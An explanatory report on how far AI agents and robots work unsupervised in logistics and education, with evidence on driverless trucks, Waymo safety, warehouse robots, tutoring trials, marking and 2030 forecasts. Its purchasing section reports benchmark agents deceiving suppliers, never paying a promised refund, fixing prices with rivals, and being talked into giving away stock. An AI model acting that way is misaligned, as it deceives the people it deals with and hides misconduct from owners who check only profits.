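Logistics companies already run machines that do a whole job with nobody present. Driverless trucks haul freight between cities in Texas. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Office work is further behind, and AI agents that buy stock and deal with suppliers are still mostly experiments.

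In their OECD scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues expect AI to do well in digital work before it can handle places like loading docks. In logistics, however, self-driving vehicles are ahead of digital systems because engineers spent more than a decade building one system for one job under limited conditions. These vehicles also don't fit well with the claim that people will decide what is critical by 2030, since a robotaxi decides for itself whether to brake for a child but asks a person for advice about a blocked lane.

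### Planning and purchasing

Much routine purchasing has run without a person for decades, and it needs no language model. A replenishment program places an order when stock falls to a set level, which it calculates from average sales and the delivery time, plus a safety margin. If a shop sells an average of 20 boxes a day, with a standard deviation of 6, and deliveries take five days, it will sell about 100 boxes during the wait. To keep the chance of running out during a wait to about 1%, the program adds 2.33 × 6 × √5, or about 31 boxes, so it reorders at 131. A human planner handles what the formula leaves out, such as a bankrupt supplier or a new product with no sales history.

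Language-model agents might take over handling some of these exceptions. Researchers have mostly tested them on very small businesses. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods by email and sets prices. Each step is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them properly for months.

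Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one failed run, the agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, could not restock the machine, decided to close the business, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. All the models had runs that collapsed similarly, usually after a small mistake about a delivery.

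Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025 that simulates a year of trading and includes some dishonest suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with an average final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, far more than either model made, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

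Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and never paid it, lied to suppliers, and agreed on prices with competing machines, which would be illegal for real American companies. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves under sensible instructions. However, an owner who checked only the profits would not have noticed the dishonesty.

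Anthropic and Andon Labs also let an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shop. Employees talked it into discounts. It sold metal cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks worth $15. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

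A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models helped, and so did ordinary office procedure, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding another agent as chief executive was less useful, because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop mostly made money, but the agent was still willing to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, and an employee had to point out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine, they persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000.

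Larger supply chains have a different problem, which is that a small change in sales can lead to a much larger change in orders. The "beer game" reproduces this in a classroom, with four players acting as a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each sees only the orders from the next player along, and goods take weeks to arrive. Suppose each player tries to hold three weeks of stock and weekly sales at the shop rise from 100 to 110. The shop orders 110 to replace what it sold and 30 more to raise its stock to the new target. The wholesaler sees orders rise from 100 to 140 and, by the same rule, orders 260, a 160% increase after a 10% rise in sales.

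Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language-model agents play this game and reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025 that the agents cut total costs by up to 67% compared with teams of students. The best results depended on the choice of model and on how much information the agents shared. Students are also a weak baseline. In John Sterman's 1989 study of the game, teams' costs were about ten times those of a simple ordering rule. If the students in the newer experiment did as badly, the best agents' costs would still have been about three times those of the rule.

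For setting routine order quantities, a formula is cheaper and easier to check than an agent. An agent is more useful for reading a supplier's email or finding an alternative source, as long as the purchasing software limits the agent's spending and sends unusual contracts to a buyer.

### The warehouse

Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed one million robots across more than 300 sites. Most of them move things, such as the low, wheeled robots that carry shelves or carts to people who pick items from them. Software plans the routes, and there are too many trips for a person to approve each one. Amazon says a newer AI model for coordinating this traffic has cut the robots' travel time by 10%.

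Picking up individual objects is harder because a large retailer stocks millions of different ones. Amazon's Vulcan robot has sensors that measure force, so it can push items aside on a crowded shelf without crushing them. The company says the robot can handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, and that it can detect when it cannot move an item and refer the task to a person. Amazon's engineers reported in 2025 that a version of the robot had put goods away more than 500,000 times in a working warehouse, at about the speed of a person.

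A robot that can handle 75% of items could pick only about 42% of three-item orders by itself, if each item's suitability were independent of the others. Amazon partly avoids this problem by giving the robot the highest and lowest shelves, which are awkward for people to reach, and leaving the middle ones to staff.

The other exceptions are mostly physical, such as a leaking bottle, a torn label, a bag snagged on another, or a dropped box in a robot's path. They go to a warehouse worker or maintenance technician who can fix them. That person is in a better position than a doctor reviewing a finished recommendation, because the error is usually visible and the object is at hand.

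Automation still reduces the number of workers needed. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025, citing internal documents, that Amazon's most automated warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, employed about a quarter fewer people than it would have needed without the machines, which left about three quarters of the jobs in place. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture.

### The long haul

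The Pittsburgh company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, at the truck manufacturer's request, it put an observer who was not meant to drive back in the driver's seat. Aurora promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that a new fleet would not need this "partner-requested observer", and in July Aurora (2026) announced that trucks from the new fleet were on the road with nobody behind the wheel.

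Aurora's driverless truck network had ten routes by February 2026. One runs about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, another carries berries between Dallas and Laredo, and a third serves a sand mine in West Texas. Bad weather constrained driverless work in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to Aurora (2026). The company has since approved the trucks for rain, fog and heavy wind. Remote staff can guide a truck but do not steer it. The trucks still cannot do some ordinary things, such as sound their own horns, according to *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* (Financial Express, 2026).

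By October 2026 Aurora had passed 500,000 driverless miles and reported no collisions that it attributed to its system. The record is good but short. American police report roughly 1.5 crashes per million miles driven by large trucks, regardless of fault, so an ordinary truck would have about an even chance of covering 500,000 miles without one. By the earlier rule of thumb for rare failures, Aurora's record shows only that its true rate of collisions attributed to the system is probably below six per million miles. The company also decides which collisions to attribute to its system, and about half the miles were driven before February 2026, with an observer still on board.

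Until this autumn, an old rule about warning triangles made it harder to expand driverless truck fleets. When a truck stops on a highway, its driver must place three triangles around it within ten minutes, which a driverless truck cannot do. Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2024) refused. It gave Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025. A year later it granted an exemption that also covers other companies and lasts until October 2031. Companies that use the exemption must report crashes within five days, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

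The exemption applies to trucks at level 4 of the driving scale, where the system drives without human help under specified conditions. Feng and colleagues use a different scale, in which a level 4 agent waits for a user's approval.

Truckers objected that a beacon on the cab is little use if the truck is on its side or its lights have failed. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) quotes the agency's reply that people also misplace warning triangles or are too badly hurt to place them, and that it has "no data suggesting" beacons fail more often. That reply is partly reasonable, but with so few driverless trucks there could hardly be much data yet. The Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption "regulatory malpractice".

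Aurora planned to have 200 trucks in operation by the end of 2026. When it issued its third-quarter report on 28 October, it had built just over 20 trucks that were about to join the fleet and expected to make 20 a week from early December, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026). Aurora also says it will have 30,000 trucks by 2030, which would be about 1% of the heavy tractors on American roads and 150 times its target for the end of 2026.

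Most of Aurora's competitors are at an earlier stage on public highways. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026) reports that Kodiak has delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with a safety observer aboard and plans to remove the observer between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026. Volvo expects to start driverless runs with Aurora's system in early 2027. California now permits driverless trucks, but Aurora must first test there with drivers.

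### City streets and the human benchmark

Waymo carries passengers rather than parcels, but it offers the best evidence on how safely a machine drives on the streets a delivery van would use. The city totals on Waymo's website add up to about 271 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. Several groups have compared its crashes with those of human drivers, using different measures.

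Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, published crash comparisons in 2024, covering 7.1 million miles, and in 2025, covering 56.7 million. The second is in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Another Waymo team worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to count insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison in 2026.

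| Comparison | What it counted | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| Insurance claims | Claims for bodily injury | 92% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 92% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% |
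| IIHS, 2026 | Police-reportable crashes | 68% |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% |

The last figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo says it had 55 fewer than the benchmark, so if that is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be impressive. Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, so 271 million miles is too few to show whether Waymo prevents them.

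The choice of human benchmark is open to several objections:

- The average human driver includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety systems. The insurance study tested part of this by using only the newest human-driven cars as the benchmark. Waymo's advantage in injury claims fell only from 92% to 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Nobody has made an equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers.
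- Waymo drives only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out. The benchmark comes from the same areas, so this is a limit on where the results apply more than a flaw in them. Waymo has also started to carry passengers on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the benchmark has to follow the changing mix of roads.
- Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which makes its crashes look milder. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash causes an injury.

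Empty miles also raise the number of crashes per journey. If half of all miles are empty, Waymo drives 200 miles to carry passengers 100 miles. The 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes per mile that IIHS found would then be a 36% reduction per journey, or 64 crashes for every 100 that private drivers have on the same journeys. Human taxi drivers also cover many miles between fares, so Waymo would compare better with taxis than with private drivers.

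Jang used federal crash reports from many operators to study which kinds of crash automated vehicles have. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the automated vehicle hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Automated vehicles also had relatively few single-vehicle crashes. Jang found no sign in the data that hard braking by automated vehicles caused other drivers to run into them.

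The operators write the crash reports themselves, which affects what outsiders can learn from them. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it followed the operator's description. Jang based the rear-end result on the recorded points of contact.

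### What remote helpers decide

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a remote employee a question, such as whether a lane is closed or which way to go round an obstruction. The employee sees the car's camera images and suggests an answer, which the software can accept or reject. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its staff had never driven a car remotely, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026). Staff can move a blocked car forward at up to 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said they had done this only in training.

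In the same letter, Waymo said it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, they are closer to consultants than to approvers. They handle slow, ambiguous situations in which the car can wait. The car alone makes the decisions most likely to kill someone, because those take less than a second. The claim about 2030 would leave critical decisions to people, which is physically impossible for most of driving.

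Tesla's remote staff can take direct control of its cars. Federal records contain five collisions in which they had done so, all at low speed. In one, a car climbed a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over, so five crashes are not enough to tell whether remote driving is riskier than letting the car drive itself.

One helper can serve 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a helper to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests arrived together that some cars waited in the road for an answer and worsened traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service.

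If 1,000 cars requested help at the same moment and each answer took a minute, 70 otherwise idle helpers would need about 14 minutes to reach the last car. An organisation that plans its staffing around the average number of referrals will be short of people when all its machines need help at once. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would request help less often. This clears the roads but also removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars were usually right.

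### Emergencies and other failures

In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or did not respond properly to flares, smoke and traffic cones. These incidents hardly appear in crash statistics because blocking an ambulance does not count as a crash.

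Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, a failure that its averages obscure. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal because children may be crossing. As with an agent shared by 33 hospitals, one fault can affect the whole fleet, but a correction can also reach every car within days, much faster than human drivers could be retrained.

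A person in the vehicle is not a reliable safeguard either. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, another robotaxi developer, after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* (2026) says the cars changed lanes into other vehicles and hit stationary objects. Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles that August. The monitors may have prevented many other crashes, but they had the same difficulty as other human reviewers and far less time to react.

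Federal policy is nevertheless becoming more permissive. Later in July, NHTSA allowed Amazon's Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years and began work on a national performance standard. It also asked for comments on new guidance that will cover remote assistance. Members of Congress have proposed emergency hotlines and mandatory procedures for dealing with emergency services.

The final few metres of a delivery are a smaller but persistent problem. In a service that Waymo and DoorDash started in Phoenix, a driverless car brings groceries to the kerb, and the customer has to come out and take them from the boot. Customers who cannot manage the stairs still need a human courier. NHTSA is reviewing an application from the company Robomart for a slow delivery vehicle.

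### Why logistics can automate further, and where it cannot

This work is easier to leave to machines than most of medicine, partly because companies can restrict the operating conditions. Aurora picks its routes and approves each kind of weather its trucks may drive in, and Amazon keeps many of its robots on a floor where staff do not normally walk. Feedback is also quick and fairly clear. A company soon knows whether a pallet has arrived, and millions of miles of driving produce enough crashes to measure how often they happen. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, it took years to learn which cancers had been missed.

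The third feature is that the machine can usually stop. A warehouse robot can stand still in a doubtful case until someone comes, causing only a short delay. A system that can wait with little harm can refer many more such cases to people than one that must act at once. It can also tolerate a slower human response, which is why one Waymo helper can serve so many cars.

Stopping is much less safe outside a warehouse. An 80,000-pound truck on the shoulder of a highway is a hazard, which is why the triangle rule exists. A robotaxi does harm if it stops in front of a fire engine, and several hundred stopped cars can block a city. Restricting operating conditions also becomes harder as a company grows, because new routes bring snow, roadworks and unfamiliar local rules. Aurora's clean record in Texas would be only weak evidence of how safely its trucks would drive in a Minnesota winter.

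Purchasing decisions are harder to automate than their low physical risk suggests, because feedback is slower. A buyer may not find out until December that an agent ordered too many winter coats in June. If the agent gets a good price by lying to a supplier, the accounts will show a saving, but the damage to the relationship may take longer to appear.

A self-driving truck that detects a fault can protect other drivers by pulling over, but its delivery may be urgent. If it is carrying dialysis fluid for a clinic, someone at the carrier still has to call the clinic and find another truck.

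## Independent work in education

AI systems can already tutor a student for a whole session without anyone checking what they write. In a large test of exam practice, students with AI tutors learned about as much as students with human ones. People mostly still decide marks and other matters that affect a student's future, and England's exam regulator requires this for marking. Failures are harder to notice than in freight, because a student can hand in excellent homework for months while learning very little.

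### A tutor whose every message a person checked

Google and Eedi, a British company with an online maths platform, directly measured how often a supervised AI tutor needs correction. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes their seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions on the platform for an hour a week. Anyone who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and then tried it again.

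The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint about their particular mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained for teaching. One of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, read every draft LearnLM wrote before sending, editing or replacing it.

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. Some edits only removed an emoji, and half changed 59 characters or fewer. About 44% of the edits changed the pace of the conversation, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. Nearly 20% changed the tone or added a personal touch, such as greeting a pupil the tutor had helped before.

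Mistakes in the maths were rare. When the tutors reviewed the drafts they had changed, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The published error rate of 0.1% divides those five by all 3,617 drafts, but the review left out the drafts that tutors had sent unchanged, so any errors they overlooked reached pupils without being counted. Even if the tutors had caught only one error in five, there would have been about 25 errors, or 0.7% of the drafts. The platform also made LearnLM's task easier by giving it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

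The AI was weaker at knowing when to stop asking questions, and such problems add up over a conversation. If each message had an independent 74.4% chance of needing no change, only about 5% of ten-message conversations would need no changes. Edits probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the real share is likely higher. Still, the trial does not show that three quarters of the pupils could have done without the human tutor.

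The table gives the pupils' later results, which the researchers adjusted for earlier performance.

| Result after help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on at least one later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

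The last row is the best measure of learning, because the pupils had not yet received help with the new topic. LearnLM led human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it may have been no better or even slightly worse. Each unit builds directly on the one before, so this did not test what pupils remembered weeks later.

No pupil used LearnLM without a tutor checking it. The results are good evidence for combining LearnLM with a tutor, but little evidence of what would happen without the tutor. Supervised use might still save labour, and 82% of the tutors said the most useful feature was supporting several pupils at once. But the trial was not designed to measure how many pupils one tutor could supervise, which largely determines whether the arrangement is affordable. Eedi planned a further trial in the United States for 2026.

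An earlier American system reverses the roles, with the AI suggesting what to say and a human tutor running the conversation. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports that pupils whose tutors had this help were four percentage points more likely to master a session's topic, and that the help cost about $20 per tutor a year. By a rough calculation, the effect of a full year on a standard test would be only 0.024 standard deviations. A bad suggestion does no harm if the tutor ignores it, but the tutor still has to do the teaching.

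### Tutoring without a supervisor

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), from the company Handshake AI, is the largest comparison of human tutors with unsupervised AI. It tested 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Each person spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. The 13 AI tutors planned the lessons, wrote the practice problems and taught by text chat, and nobody reviewed their work.

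Students with AI tutors gained about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two more correct answers out of 27. Their average gain was 0.6 points below that of students with human tutors. The results met the researchers' definition of equivalence overall and for the maths section, but not for the verbal section. Computing for the cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents per session, while the researchers assumed that a human tutor cost $75 an hour.

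The final test came straight after the lesson, so the equivalence may not last. The participants were also young adults who had agreed to spend an hour practising for an exam, whereas a teenager with homework due in the morning may want only the answer.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils practise maths with a plain version of GPT-4, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with the plain version solved 48% more practice problems than those with no AI but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without AI. Pupils who got hints solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test than those who had practised with no AI.

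Hints therefore prevented the harm but did not produce a gain. Practice scores were also a very poor guide to learning, even with the safer design.

A physics trial at Harvard had a much better result. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class with active learning, in which students work on problems instead of just listening. The students learned more with the AI, in less time. They were highly motivated, and the researchers had built the tutor around the course. Pupils in a World Bank programme in Nigeria also gained from using Microsoft Copilot, but they used it in after-school English classes where teachers guided them.

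### Which designs help pupils learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combined 14 studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which would be enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But the average includes both helpful and harmful tools, so a school can't use it to predict the effect of a particular tool.

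In six more useful experiments, everyone had the same AI tool, but researchers steered some learners to use it differently, for example by using a prompt that withheld answers or requiring them to take notes. This raised later test scores in four of the six, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In another, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in whole questions but did not raise their exam scores, so telling students how to use AI well may not be enough.

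Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the second gain could be due to chance. Students who used AI only to do the writing for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but did no better when writing unaided a week later. Only about six or seven students fell into this group, and they chose to use AI this way, so the comparison is weak on its own, though it fits the Turkish result.

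The helpful designs mostly make the student attempt the problem before the AI reveals much. In several, a teacher also decides what the AI is for. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, tested this with 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and maths courses. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as tutors that asked questions and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later.

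Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared whole classes and by 0.32 when they compared individual students. The interval for the first figure runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the benefit may be small. The instructors used 33 types of tool, and the trial was too small to show which ones worked. The tools also did not always behave as the instructors had designed. One instructor changed a chatbot's instructions several times, but it kept answering questions meant for students to discuss.

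*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a more closely directed approach, which Google and Fab AI tested in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. A teacher introduced each lesson, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion. After about eight weeks, scores on an outside company's tests were 0.26 standard deviations higher than in ordinary classes. Some of the gain may have come from the devices or the work in pairs, because the ordinary classes did not get the same lessons without AI.

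Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. On the trial's estimates, a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. This is a concern for any school that wants AI to replace extra help for its weakest pupils, because they most need the teacher.

In both trials the AI answered students without a person approving each message. The instructors chose the aims, set the tasks and decided whether and when to use the AI. This is close to the weak reading of the claim about 2030, in which AI handles bounded tasks alone, but far from AI running a course.

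### Why failed learning is hard to see

Pupils who use AI on their own can do better on homework but worse in exams taken without it. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores in monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%.

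About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI, which suggests that AI did the work for them. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils saw little drop in their exam scores. The full loss in entrance exam scores, 18% for university and 24% for senior high school, took about two years to appear. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) reports a lower average loss of about 7% on these exams, because the larger figures apply only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years.

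These numbers need caution because the pupils chose when to start using AI and later reported the date themselves. A pupil who was losing interest in school might have started copying answers from AI and done worse in exams anyway. The fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which would take an average pupil to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects makes the figure look about twice as large as it would for a single subject, but even half of it would be a very large effect.

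The pattern matches that of the Turkish experiment, which did assign pupils at random. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of records from the maths platform ALEKS, likewise found that generative AI reduced both study time and learning. In a small statistics course, *Beyond Access* (2026) found that students' scores when practising with AI were not good evidence of what they could do alone.

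Students also cannot easily judge how AI affects their later test scores. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their scores by about 25 percentage points, but the measured gain was about four.

A school cannot tell whether a pupil is learning just by checking an AI tutor's messages. Every message may be correct, yet the pupil may learn nothing because they read fluent answers instead of doing the work that would have taught the skill. Short, regular tests without AI would reveal the problem much sooner than an entrance exam. Software could also alert a teacher when a pupil's homework scores rise while these test scores fall.

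### Lesson preparation

Preparing lessons is easier to delegate, because a teacher can read the plan before any pupil sees it. In 2024, the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, published a trial involving 259 science teachers at 68 schools. Teachers with ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent about 56 minutes a week on planning, compared with 82 minutes for teachers without AI. A panel that reviewed samples of the materials noticed no difference in quality.

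The AI tutors in StudentBench planned lessons alone. In a second part of the study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons between pairs of AI-written plans and tended to prefer those by Anthropic's models. Northcutt and colleagues did not include plans written by people, so these ratings cannot show whether a teacher would have done better.

Practice problems need closer checking than plans, because a pupil may learn a mistake from a wrong answer key. Students disputed the answers to about 11% of the maths problems they attempted with GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate for any AI tutor in the study. Some of those students were probably wrong. A teacher who checks the answers in advance would catch many errors, but has no chance to do so when an AI tutor writes the problems during a session.

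### Marking

Automated marking is older than language models, and some of it needs little human help. In 2024 Texas began using a program to score written answers in its state school tests. People rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those where the program has low confidence. Some medical systems also refer low-confidence cases to people. On the GRE, a person and a program each score an essay, and a second person scores it if the two scores differ by too much.

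A program's marks can agree well with human marks on average and still be unfair to particular groups. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) found that a program and human raters gave similar scores to most groups on two large exams, but the program gave higher scores than the raters did to essays from mainland China. In 2024 Johnson and Zhang of the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 school essays on a six-point scale. It scored them about 0.9 points lower than people did, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils. An exam board could add 0.9 to every mark, but Asian American pupils would still score about 0.2 points lower than people had marked them. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a board would have to repeat the test on any model it wanted to use.

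Human marking is an imperfect standard. In 2018 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, estimated that 96% of maths candidates received the grade that the most senior examiners would have given, compared with only 52% of candidates for a combined qualification in English language and literature. In a subject like English, a machine could therefore disagree with a human marker quite often and still mark no worse than the human.

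Human errors tend to cancel out when different people mark different answers. If a paper has ten answers, each with its own marker, and the markers' errors are independent with a standard deviation of one mark, the total will typically be wrong by about three marks. If one AI system takes a mark off every answer because it is biased against a pupil's style, the pupil loses ten marks. A language model may also give the same essay different marks on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but not a consistent bias.

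Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker, and its rules require human judgement in each marking decision. In January 2026 it wrote that AI was promising for training markers and checking the quality of marking but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" (Ofqual, 2026). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that an assessor must be a person, even when a school or college does the marking.

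Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, also told MPs that pupils taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a mark. Appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Ofqual (2024) first published its broader policy on AI in April 2024, and a July 2026 revision gives more weight to innovation and growth, alongside fairness and public confidence.

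Requiring human judgement leaves open how independent of the AI that judgement must be. To limit automation bias, a person could mark first, and the AI could then flag scripts where its own mark is very different. This would use AI to check quality, as Ofqual suggests, but would save much less labour than letting the AI mark alone.

### Decisions about a pupil's future

Software already selects each pupil's next exercise, and a poor choice usually wastes only a few minutes. University admission or placement in a lower-ability class can affect years of someone's education, and the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems used for either purpose as high-risk.

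England tried a more automatic approach to exam results in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Ofqual used a statistical model, much simpler than today's AI, to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had predicted. The model lowered almost 40% of them. It relied partly on each school's past results, so an outstanding pupil at a weak school could get a lower grade because earlier pupils had done badly. The model kept national results close to those of earlier years, but some pupils lost university places because of their lowered grades. After protests, the government dropped the adjustments within days.

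An accusation of cheating can be just as serious, and schools now have software that estimates whether AI wrote an essay. In April 2026, Ofqual advised exam boards to treat the results of such tools as evidence, but not to decide a case on them alone, according to Digital Watch's *England's Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*.

A calculation supports that advice. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 90% of those and 2% of the essays pupils wrote themselves. It will flag 90 essays by AI and 18 by pupils, so one accusation in six would be false. A teacher can compare a flagged essay with the pupil's earlier work and ask the pupil to explain the argument, which gives her evidence that the detector does not provide.

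## What forecasters expect by 2030, and why they differ

AI agents already do some bounded jobs alone in hospitals, on highways and in schools. They will do most of the complex work there by 2030 only if they become more capable and organisations put them to use. Most published forecasts cover only capability. Forecasters who expect this change soon point out that at least one leading AI company seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before. Forecasters who expect it later point to agents' weaker results on real work and to how slowly safety-critical fields adopt new technology.

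### What the forecasts ask

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its regular panel of AI experts when AI systems would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. This question is the closest to the claim. FRI also asked members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record in forecasting competitions.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
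|---|---|---|
| FRI, 2026 | 80% success at eight-hour tasks | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2037 |
| FRI, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters 2047, experts 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

The dates in the second row assume that such a system arrives before 2100, which the panel thought about 80% likely. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and its two questions had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The second question is harder partly because the system must also assemble a model car.

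An expert can, without contradiction, expect AI systems to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030 and to reach the broader milestone two decades later. A system that could do a day's work in many occupations would still miss the broader milestone if it were worse than most professionals in one of them.

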